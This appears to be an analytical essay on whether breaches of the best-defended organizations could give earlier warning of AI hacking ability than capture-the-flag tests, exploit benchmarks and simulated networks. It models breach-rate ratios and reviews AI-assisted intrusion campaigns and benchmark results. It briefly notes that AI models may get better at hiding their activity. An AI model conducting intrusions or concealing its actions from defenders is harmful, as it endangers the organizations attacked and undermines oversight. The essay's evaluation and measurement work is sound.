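# Breaches of the Best-Defended Organizations as an Early Sign of AI Hacking Ability

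## The question, and who counts as well defended

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can help people break into computer systems by finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. A model running as an AI agent, which uses software tools to plan and carry out a series of actions, can take many steps of an attack without a person directing each one. Developers and governments usually judge this ability by testing models on practice targets, but real break-ins might also provide evidence. If AI is making attackers more capable, the change might show first at the organizations that are hardest to break into, such as intelligence agencies, large technology companies and leading security firms, because most attackers used to fail there. The question is whether comparing breaches of these organizations with breaches of everyone else would reveal a gain in hacking ability better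 or sooner than the tests do.

An intrusion is any unauthorized access to an organization's systems, whether or not the intruder takes anything. A breach is an intrusion with consequences, usually stolen or exposed data, though each source of breach data defines the term differently. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker knows of it or has a fix. A capture-the-flag test is a hacking exercise in which a model must retrieve a hidden string of text from a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a model can attempt a multi-step attack.

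### The cybercrime that did not appear

Models' scores on such tests rose for years, and some forecasters expected crime to rise with them. One forecaster wrote *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, an informal post of predictions for the next year or so. The writer expected attacks to become cheaper and more people to be able to carry them out, enough to produce a statistically significant rise over earlier years, but did not think language models would make the worst attacks worse within two or three years. The writer was later a little surprised that ordinary cybercrime had not grown much more than it had.

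Others saw less to explain. In 2025 John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out, in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that even the costliest attacks do limited damage relative to the world economy. NotPetya, perhaps the most expensive destructive malware ever, cost about $10 billion, and very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Transformer that the results of early attempts to have an AI break into a network by itself "aren't great". A 2026 article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, noted that predictions of catastrophic cyberattacks are as old as the World Wide Web and have not come true.

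The situation has since changed. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a count by the security firm CrowdStrike in which attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. That figure is weaker evidence of extra crime than it seems, because it would also rise if the same criminals made the same number of attacks but started using AI. By September 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was warning that lone operators could run hacking campaigns at the level of a state (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). In December, hackers tied to China were reported to have used an AI tool to get into CIA and FBI networks.

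Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said crime trailed so far behind test scores because of restricted access to the best models, high costs and little incentive to change tactics that already worked. They said all of these barriers were starting to fall. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin considered a similar lack of visible attacks in 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. He suggested that the models' guardrails might be working, that bad actors might be slow to adapt, or that most breaches might still be stealthy.

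A breach count measures only the ability that attackers use, which can be well below what a model is capable of. If guardrails or inertia hold attackers back, the ability exists but nobody is using it against real targets, so only a test can detect it. If breaches are happening but going unnoticed, the count will catch up, possibly years late.

### What makes an indicator lead

Economists have worked on a comparable problem since the 1930s, trying to find statistics that turn before the economy does. The Conference Board is the business research group that publishes the main US indexes, and its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* sorts indicators by timing. A leading indicator changes direction before what it is used to predict, as housing permits tend to do before a recession. A coincident indicator, such as employment, moves with the economy. A lagging indicator, such as the average duration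 of unemployment, turns afterwards and helps confirm that an earlier movement was real.

Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, scored 122 statistical series on six criteria:

- economic significance: there is an understood reason for the series to move when it does
- statistical adequacy: the data reliably measure what they are supposed to measure
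- conformity: the series has turned when the economy turned, and has given few false signals
- consistent timing: the lead is about the same length each time
- smoothness: a change of direction stands out from the noise
- currency: the figures come out promptly

They called the first of these the *sine qua non*, and gave little weight to a series, however good its record, unless it represented something with a key role in the business cycle. They were nearly as firm about promptness, and thought a series that arrived five or six months late would be of little use in deciding whether a turn was under way.

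The Conference Board concedes that no single statistic fully qualifies as a leading indicator of recessions, so it combines ten into an index. Even the index misleads people who read it mechanically. An old rule of thumb says that three straight monthly declines signal a recession, but the rule gave four false alarms between 1959 and 1999. Requiring four months of decline removes two of those false alarms but catches only three of the period's six recessions.

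Breaches of elite defenders do fairly well on significance, because there is a clear reason why better attackers should get into organizations that used to keep them out. Smoothness is a problem, since a small group of organizations will suffer few known breaches in any year and one more or less can look like a trend. Promptness is worse, because the dwell time, from an intruder's first access to discovery, is followed by the disclosure lag, from discovery to public report. *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 report on AI developers' security, notes that most of the advanced groups that carry out long, targeted intrusions go undiscovered for years. Late discoveries also change the counts for past years, and the checklist in *Leading Economic Indicators*, a set of University at Albany teaching slides, includes later revision as another question to consider for any indicator.

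Experts surveyed for *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) expected AI to tip the balance toward attackers by 31.7 percent within two years, 12.8 percent within five and only 0.46 percent within ten. If they are right, attackers' advantage from AI will be greatest early on, and a measure that takes two years to register it would miss much of that period.

Whether these breaches are an early sign also depends on what they are supposed to precede. Breaches of elite defenders come after the hacking ability that causes them, but they could come before widespread harm if methods that first work against the strongest targets later become cheap enough to use on everyone. They could reveal an ability before test results do only where the tests miss something that real attackers can do.

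### RAND's five levels

An elite defender is an organization whose security is among the strongest in the world. An ordinary organization is a business or public body with typical security spending and staff. Reputation alone is an unreliable way to tell them apart. The most explicit standard available comes from RAND, a US research organization. RAND designed it to help AI developers prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, sorted attacking operations into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level to match each class.

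| Level | What a system at this level can probably stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, at a pace of over 100 such operations a year |
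| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such states care about most |

RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Level 5 also requires the weights to be on a completely isolated network except when in production use. In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to specify its requirements. The experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

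The leading AI developers appear to be around the middle of this scale. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify this independently (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, published in The Jerusalem Post). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The exact rating is open to dispute, but Anthropic concedes that these companies cannot reliably keep out a determined state. Its August 2026 risk report described state attackers with new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its safeguards and added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

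A breach tells us little about AI hacking ability unless we know who the attacker was. If a major intelligence service stole from a company at level 3, we would learn almost nothing about AI, because such services could already do that. If a lone criminal with an AI agent did the same, it would suggest that the criminal could now do what attackers one or two classes higher can do.

RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system can likely stop, and also gives each level a benchmark, which is a list of concrete measures. The benchmark is the safer basis for choosing the elite group. If organizations were sorted by the attackers they could stop, a successful break-in by a criminal gang would show that the victim had never been at level 3. The victim would then drop out of the elite group, and the group's record would never include a breach. Whoever makes the comparison would have to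 choose the members by the measures they had in place, before looking at who was breached.

### Hard targets and cheap attacks

The comparison between elite and ordinary organizations depends on separating a rise in attackers' peak capability, meaning the hardest target they can break into, from attacks becoming faster or cheaper. An attacker who can only get into badly defended businesses may learn to do it ten times as fast without becoming able to enter anywhere new. CSIS argues that AI's main effect so far is of this second kind, making existing methods "faster, cheaper, and more accessible". That should raise breaches mostly among ordinary organizations, while a rise in peak capability should show up among elite defenders.

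People who disagree about AI's dangers tend to agree that the hardest targets are in a separate class. Halstead thought in 2025 that the most secure systems, which stymie the best human hackers, set a very high bar for AI. Wiblin was far more alarmed and said in April 2026 that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth, but he later withdrew the claim as overstated. He noted that only the best state-level attackers had ever shown they could break into iPhones remotely, and that he had never meant to include the most hardened and closely monitored networks, such as those of military and intelligence bodies.

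However, cheap AI could lead to breaches of elite defenders without any gain in skill, by letting attackers make more attempts. RAND's experts rated how likely a single operation was to succeed, and RAND warned that many attempts raise the chance that at least one will. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each attempt against a strong defender has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of getting in with ten attempts and about 63 percent with a hundred. More attempts don't help if the attacker has no way past a defense, because *p* is then zero. A hundred attempts on a well-monitored network are also unlikely to be independent, because the defenders will notice some of them and respond.

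### Strong organizations with weak corners

Heavy spending on security does not protect every part of an organization equally. RAND names US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the heavily defended organizations that have suffered severe breaches, and its catalogue of attack routes includes break-ins that had little to do with the main defenses. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Getting in that way shows that an attacker was patient or lucky, but not how capable they are at their best. Similarly, if a developer locks down its model weights but leaves another copy on a less secure machine, a thief can take that copy.

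RAND assigns its security levels to systems rather than whole companies, so a single company can have several. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the scale to a developer's research ideas. These are much harder to contain than model weights because they are spread over source code, documents, messages and the memories of staff, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A developer could plausibly protect its weights at one level and its ideas at a lower one.

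A careful comparison would therefore count breaches of well-defended systems. But public accounts of a breach usually name the organization and may include little detail about which machines the intruders reached or how well defended those machines were. Without that detail, the theft of a mailbox from an intelligence agency's press office would count the same as the theft of a classified database.

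## How comparing breach rates could reveal attackers' progress

A breach rate is the number of breaches per organization per year in a defined group. The rate that appears in public records is the product of three factors:

reported breaches per organization = attempts × chance of success per attempt × chance that someone finds and reports the breach

Attackers' skill mainly affects their chance of success, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Comparing the breach rates of two groups might reveal it. The rate ratio is the breach rate of elite defenders divided by that of ordinary organizations. If a new law doubles the share of breaches that every organization discloses, both rates double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio also stays the same if a crime wave doubles attempts everywhere. It changes only when something affects one group more than the other, and the hope is that this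 will often be attackers' growing ability to get past the best defenses.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the harm done. They distinguished "efficacy uplift" (attacks succeed more often) and "volume uplift" (there are more attacks) from "target uplift" (attackers can go after larger and better-defended victims). The rate ratio is meant to detect target uplift. Using estimates from human experts and from language models playing experts, they judged that AI raised the risk in seven of nine attack scenarios. The estimates showed no consistent difference in how much AI helped weak and strong attackers. The team advised against relying on the exact numbers, which are based on opinion rather than observation.

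The number of attempts is the factor least likely to cancel out of the ratio. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Office of Financial Research, reports that firms' exposure to attack rises with revenue in every industry, although the exposure scores come from a ratings company's model, not a count of attacks. Elite defenders are often large, so they probably attract more attempts than a typical business. A constant difference would not matter, because it would shift the ratio equally every year, but attackers can change targets. *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) uses game theory to show that attackers who want money tend to turn toward less-protected targets, other things being equal, so well-protected organizations can deter them by advertising their defenses. An elite defender that visibly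 improves its security might therefore face fewer attempts as well as a lower chance that each one succeeds.

### Why hard targets should respond most

The ratio rises with attackers' skill only if better attackers gain proportionally more against strong defenses than against weak ones. A simple curve has this property. Put attackers' capability and targets' difficulty on the same scale, and let

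success = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − capability))

where exp is the exponential function. An attacker whose capability equals the target's difficulty succeeds half the time. Now give ordinary organizations a difficulty of 2 and elite defenders a difficulty of 6, and let capability rise from 1 to 2. Success against an ordinary organization goes from 27 percent to 50 percent, which is 1.9 times as high. Success against an elite defender goes from 0.67 percent to 1.8 percent, or 2.7 times as high. With attempts and reporting unchanged, the rate ratio rises by about 45 percent.

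In absolute terms, ordinary organizations still suffer far more. They lose 23 more contests in every hundred, and elite defenders lose about one more.

The result depends on the assumed curve, and nobody has measured the curve that real attacks follow. If success follows a normal distribution instead, the same rise in capability roughly triples the success rate against ordinary organizations and multiplies it by 110 against elite defenders. With the Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails, the success rate doubles against ordinary organizations but rises only 24 percent against elite defenders, so the ratio of elite to ordinary breach rates falls. With fat tails, mediocre attackers sometimes get into well-defended organizations by luck. Real attacks may be somewhat like this, because strong organizations have weak points, such as the home computer that led to the LastPass breach.

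Layered defenses provide a better argument than any particular curve. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that an intruder may need to get past a firewall, antivirus software and monitoring, and that a misstep at any stage could foil the attack. If an attacker has probability *s* of getting past each of *k* independent layers, the chance of getting past them all is *s*ᵏ. Suppose better tools raise *s* from 50 to 60 percent. Against the two layers of RAND's level 3, the chance of success rises from 25 to 36 percent, a factor of 1.4. Against the eight layers of level 5, the improvement compounds further, and the chance rises from 0.39 to 1.7 percent, a factor of 4.3. But the argument requires AI to help at every layer. If one of the eight still stops everyone, progress on the other seven produces no breaches.

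### Four things that move the ratio

The table applies the first curve to four changes. The starting values are illustrative, with an ordinary organization facing 0.4 serious attempts a year, an elite defender facing 30, capability set at 1, and half of all breaches becoming known.

| Change | Ordinary: reported breaches per 100 organizations a year | Elite: reported breaches per 100 organizations a year | Rate ratio |
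|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 5.4 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Attackers' capability rises from 1 to 2 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 2.7 |
| Cheaper attacks triple the attempts on ordinary organizations | 16.1 | 10.0 | 0.6 |
| Capability rises to 2, but elite defenders adopt AI first and their difficulty rises from 6 to 7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| All elite breaches come to light, instead of half | 5.4 | 20.1 | 3.7 |

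The ratio starts above one because elite defenders attract many more attempted breaches. Its level therefore can't be used to tell who is better defended, and only changes in it are of interest.

Higher capability raises the ratio, as intended, but cheaper attacks lower it. If AI brings both, the second effect can outweigh the first. With capability at 2 and three times as many attempts on ordinary organizations, the ratio is 0.9, half its starting value, even though elite breaches have nearly tripled. Anyone using the ratio should therefore also track the elite breach rate on its own.

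Defensive AI could raise or lower the ratio, depending on which organizations benefit most. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect the best-defended companies to benefit first because they have the money and staff to adopt new tools. Google had already used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed it before release. Lohn expects AI that hardens software to help smaller, lower-profile organizations more than major providers, whose skilled teams already fix their most serious flaws quickly. If Lohn is right, the ratio could give a false alarm. In the starting case, raising ordinary organizations' difficulty from 2 to 3 more than halves their breaches and lifts the ratio to 4.2, even though attackers' ability hasn't changed.

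The change in reporting produces a larger jump than the real gain in capability does. Unequal reporting is also common. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) from the Cyentia Institute, a cyber risk research firm, found a very high number of incidents at public bodies relative to how many of them exist. The institute attributes this to disclosure rules that typically go further than those for private companies.

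Better attackers may also make reporting worse. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, AI models are likely to get better at hiding their activity, and most attacks never become public even now. In the example, if capability rises to 2 while the share of elite breaches that are reported drops from 50 to 20 percent, the reported rate is 10.8 per hundred, barely above its starting value. Cyentia suspects that something similar happened around 2013, when the number of reported incidents levelled off as intruders turned to slower, stealthier methods.

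### The ratio by size of firm

No one publishes a rate ratio for elite defenders, but Cyentia's study has a rough equivalent by revenue. Drawing on a collection of more than 150,000 publicly reported incidents, Cyentia compared the number of incidents with the number of firms in each size group. From around 2009, when the series starts, to 2024, the resulting multiple fell from 3,600 to 620 for companies with over $100 billion in revenue and rose from 0.24 to 0.53 for those with under $10 million. The largest companies' rate therefore fell from about 15,000 times the smallest companies' rate to about 1,200 times, a 13-fold drop.

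Attackers almost certainly did not get worse over those fifteen years. Cyentia's data don't show causes, so the institute could only speculate that criminals may have shifted to attacking easy targets in bulk, small firms may have put more of their business online than they could defend, and large firms may have bought better security. The first two changes would raise the bottom of the ratio, and the third would lower the top. Any of them could hide a gain in attackers' skill.

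Size is a poor measure of how well a firm is defended, though, and the decline in the largest firms' own risk is much smaller. Cyentia says in one place that their yearly chance of an incident fell by 50 percent and in another that it fell by a third, while the chance for smaller firms more than doubled. Equifax, an American credit bureau, was large but had weak security. It had audits, security staff and an executive responsible for security, and Murphy and Stone think an outsider would have struggled to guess how weak its practices were. In March 2017 it missed one old application when fixing a newly announced flaw. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until the end of July.

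### What fifty organizations can prove

Suppose researchers track fifty elite defenders that together report five breaches a year. Five is a reasonable guess because, according to the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insight Study 20/20*, over 60 percent of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, had at least one incident in a decade. If the risk was the same every year, about 9 percent had an incident each year, which is equivalent to four or five companies in a group of fifty.

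If breaches occur independently at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an average of five breaches a year, nine or more will occur by chance in 6.8 percent of years, and ten or more in 3.2 percent. Researchers who want a false alarm in no more than 5 percent of years must therefore wait for a year with at least ten breaches before concluding that the rate has risen.

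If the true rate doubles to ten a year, the count will reach the alarm threshold of ten in only 54 percent of years, so an annual check would miss the doubling almost half the time. If half of all breaches stay hidden, the researchers see an average of 2.5 a year before the doubling and five after it. The threshold then drops to six, and the count reaches it in only 38 percent of years after the doubling.

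A doubling in the breach rate is easier to detect over a longer period. Over two years, the expected count is ten, the threshold is 16, and a doubling reaches it 84 percent of the time. But two years is a long wait for something meant to be an early sign, and breaches take additional time to become public. Tracking a hundred organizations would give the same 84 percent in one year, but the second fifty would presumably be less well defended than the first.

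Dividing by the ordinary breach rate rules out some false explanations, but it also makes a rise in capability much harder to detect than with the plain count. In the worked example, the rise multiplies elite breaches by 2.7, from five to about 13, and ordinary breaches by 1.9. The researchers should therefore expect about nine elite breaches even if the ratio has not changed, and they need 16 to show that it has risen. They would see that many in about 28 percent of years, even if they knew the ordinary rate exactly. The plain count would reach its threshold of ten in 86 percent of years.

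Real breaches are more clustered than a Poisson distribution assumes. Many organizations use the same operating systems and cloud providers, so one flaw can let intruders into several elite defenders in the same month. Counting campaigns instead of victims would deal with this but leave even fewer events.

A broader definition of a breach would produce larger numbers. Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication, reported Cyentia's estimate that the 250 largest US firms have about a 50 percent chance of a data breach in any year, compared with 2 percent for small and mid-sized companies. Fifty of the largest firms would then have 25 or more breaches a year, and a doubling would be nearly impossible to miss. But Cyentia's more recent data includes accidental disclosures and system failures, which don't reflect attackers' skill. Counting only breaches that required a capable attacker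 lowers the numbers again.

### The case that weak targets fall first

Murphy and Stone predict that AI will do the most harm to poorly defended organizations. They call these firms "trailing-edge" because they depend on old software, understaff their security teams and are slow to install fixes, while "leading-edge" firms are willing and able to keep improving their security. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication. Most trailing-edge firms avoided serious attacks because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. AI agents can do much of the attackers' work and allow people with little training to carry out attacks. Culprits may also become harder to trace, because investigators look for human habits that AI agents may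 not show.

The economic reasoning behind this comparison predates current AI. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that an attacker who wants money needs the average gain from an attack to exceed its average cost, and that cost is the "principal brake on attacker effort". Herley separated attacks whose cost hardly grows with the number of victims, such as mass phishing emails, from those that need fresh work on each target. Attacks that need fresh work are usually unprofitable against ordinary people and firms, because an attacker cannot cheaply tell which of them are worth attacking.

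Suppose a hand-made attack on an ordinary firm costs $10,000, succeeds 27 percent of the time and yields $20,000 when it does. The average gain is only $5,400, so a rational criminal leaves the firm alone. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes worthwhile, and the firm may go from no attempts to many even though attackers are no more skilled. An elite defender with $10 million worth stealing was already worth attacking at a 0.67 percent chance of success, because the average gain was $67,000. Its safety therefore didn't depend on criminals ignoring it, though cheaper attacks may bring it more attempts too.

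Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls the same protection "attacker scarcity". Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gives the example of a 50-person software firm that is safe from expert intruders only because those intruders have better targets. It expects AI to lead attackers to target such firms too. It also expects attackers to attack more of large organizations' systems and to succeed more often in complex attacks on them. Both numbers in the ratio would then rise, and whether the ratio rose or fell would depend on which number grew faster.

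Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, is more confident that elite defenders will withstand attacks. He argues that attack depends on deception, which AI does badly, while defense depends on detection, which it does well, and that large organizations have the most data for AI to learn from. AI would then make attackers more efficient but not much more effective against the best defenders, and "soft" targets would suffer most. His forecast assumes that both sides keep adopting AI, that organizations fix the flaws it finds, and that AI does not move to a different kind of model without the weaknesses he sees in today's. He was writing in April 2026, before that autumn's attacks.

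Murphy and Stone also draw on a theoretical result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. When attackers and defenders have both invested little, further investment by both tends to favor the attacker, because there are many flaws and the two sides are unlikely to have found the same ones. When both have invested a great deal, further investment favors the defender, who can eventually find nearly every flaw in a system that doesn't change. By this reasoning, a large supply of cheap AI labor would hurt ordinary organizations and might help elite defenders. But real systems keep changing, and each change can introduce new flaws.

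At least one campaign fits the prediction well. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skills had used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks (Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*). Amazon's security chief wrote that when this attacker met stronger defenses, "they simply moved on to softer targets" (TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries*). Many attackers like this one would lower the ratio.

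The trailing-edge argument corresponds to the row of the model's table in which attempts on ordinary organizations triple. It is mostly a claim about attempts, so it could be entirely correct even if peak capability is also rising. The elite rate alone is a better guide than the ratio to whether peak capability is rising, because cheap attacks on small firms do not affect that rate.

### Attackers who do no more than they must

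Another objection is that attackers may not use new abilities at all. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, a response to the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos, Saxe argues that attackers take the easiest route to what they want. Most can already get it with phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws. Few of them therefore need a model that finds new flaws. Saxe's evidence is that convincing chatbots, voice imitation and deepfakes became cheap and easy to use without causing the flood of fraud and misinformation that many people predicted.

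A reader replied that losses in the FBI's internet crime reports had risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The increase began before capable chatbots were widely available, and we can't tell from the total how much of it involved AI.

Earlier data on attackers' habits support Saxe. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) proposed in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that criminals who carry out mass attacks put off building a new exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) until their old ones stop being profitable. They tested this on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec. As the model predicted, mass attackers mostly used one flaw per version of a program, preferred flaws that were simple to exploit and were slow to add new ones. Earlier work had found that real attacks on the web used about 100 of the roughly 50,000 flaws in public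 databases.

But in this model attackers wait because building an exploit has a large fixed cost, so if AI cuts that cost, they should replace their tools sooner. Saxe's argument is therefore strongest where old methods work so well that even a free new exploit would add nothing, and weaker where attackers were putting off building a new exploit because of the expense.

Saxe offers the argument as a reason for calm, but it also gives some reason to trust the rate ratio. If phishing and old flaws are enough against ordinary organizations, better AI will hardly change their breach rate. Those methods tend to fail against elite defenders, so attackers who want to get in have a reason to try something new. In the example, if the rise in capability affects only elite breaches, the ratio climbs from 1.9 to 5.0, a much clearer signal than the 2.7 in the table. However, a stolen password may still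 be enough to get into a poorly defended part of an elite organization.

The attackers who matter most to the indicator pick a few valuable targets, study them and tailor attacks to them. Allodi and colleagues deliberately left these groups, which account for only a small fraction of all attacks, out of their model. Lohn suggests that AI agents that make their own decisions could help such attackers inside classified networks or systems cut off from the internet, because the agents need less contact with their operators. But such an agent would also need considerable computing power, which is difficult to hide on someone else's machines.

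Lohn reviewed the main arguments about whether the internet favors attack or defense and found no single answer to which side AI will help. He is also undecided about whether weaker attackers will catch up with the strongest. Criminals could gain abilities that only the most advanced states have now if tools that find new flaws spread widely, but the gap could remain if a few companies control the best tools and restrict who can use them. If criminals did catch up, breaches of the best-defended organizations would rise because more people could attempt them, even if the strongest attackers had not improved. Investigators would have to identify the attackers, not just count the victims, to tell whether the strongest attackers had improved or others had caught up.

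## What capture-the-flag tests and simulated networks show

Testing a model directly avoids several problems with counting breaches. The tester knows who the attacker is, decides how many attempts it makes and sees every success, so nobody has to infer the chance of success from incomplete reports. If a result rests on too few attempts, the tester can also pay for more instead of waiting a year for more breaches.

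Test results are also prompt, whereas breaches can take years to become public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, before its release. It published the results on December 1, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The doubt about tests is whether the data measure what they are supposed to, which is another of Moore and Shiskin's criteria.

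### From puzzles to working exploits

The simplest tests are sets of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string. Marking is easy because the model's answer is either right or wrong. One set, Cybench, has 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model's score is the average share of tasks it solves in a single try without hints.

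AISI has its own suite, with four tiers of difficulty. No model could complete a task in the top tier, "expert", before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos that Anthropic announced, succeeded on expert tasks 73 percent of the time, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, on deliberately vulnerable targets. Two tests from spring 2026 instead use real flaws in real software. Software makers have since fixed all of these flaws, so the model gets an older version that still has them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is harder than most earlier tests because a model typically only had to show that a flaw existed in those. An attacker also has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, which can be most of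 the work.

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests AI models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The model receives the vulnerable version and the fix, and tries to build an exploit with V8's main defenses switched on. The test divides this work into 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each ability, and repeats the harder checks under changed conditions so that a model can't pass by reusing a lucky answer. The score is the average number of abilities reached.

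Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws fully enough to run its own code. No other model did so in the standard setup, though one did so twice with the help of proprietary software. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the trials of its own models, but the makers of ExploitBench checked the transcripts. In early September ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on the test.

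ExploitGym is broader, covering 898 flaws in many programs, including V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an example that triggers it. It has two hours to retrieve a newly generated string that can be read only with unauthorized access. A second AI model checks that the first used the intended flaw. In the standard version, the software's optional defenses are off.

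Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, or 17 percent, against 15 tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model a few months earlier. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can be exploited in this way at all. Mythos Preview solved 27 percent of the roughly 584 tasks that Epoch AI counts as achievable. It also captured the string 69 more times by using a flaw other than the intended one. The official score excludes those captures, which makes sense for comparing models on the same task, but in a real attack it would hardly matter which flaw the intruder used.

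### Simulated networks

A real intrusion usually takes many steps across several machines. AISI used its first cyber ranges to test whether a model could complete the whole sequence. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI scores models by the average number of steps they complete and how often they finish all 32.

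Step counts gave some warning that a model would finish the 32-step range. Opus 4.6 never finished, but its best attempt reached 28 steps (*How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 blog post). In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range centered on industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

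With only ten attempts, the change from three successes to six could be mostly luck. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would finish three or fewer of ten attempts in 27 percent of such trials, and six or more in 26 percent. Still, the first solution of Cooling Tower suggests that the newer version really was better. By the summer the question hardly mattered, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI.

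### One index from about fifteen tests

Each test covers only part of what a hacker does, and developers do not all run the same ones. Epoch AI therefore combined scores from about fifteen tests into a single number, the Cyber-ECI. The method, adapted from Epoch's general index of AI ability, estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by fitting the scores to an S-shaped curve like the one used earlier for breaches. Epoch can then compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests.

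The index combines dissimilar tests, including Cybench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's tasks and ranges, a test on the programs that hold cryptocurrency, and one test of defensive skill. Most of the scores are for a single try, but OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as passed if any of 16 tries works. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of its tries would pass such a range 81 percent of the time. This rule makes the range easier for every model, so the index can reduce the distortion by treating it as an easier test.

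The best models had followed a straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, so the trend would have produced a model this good around November 2026 rather than in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits. It was less sure about the model's advance in finding flaws, because the available tests were already too easy and companies had sharply raised their spending on the search for flaws.

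*How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different answer a month earlier. It pooled the public results and estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. The top of the range for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months.

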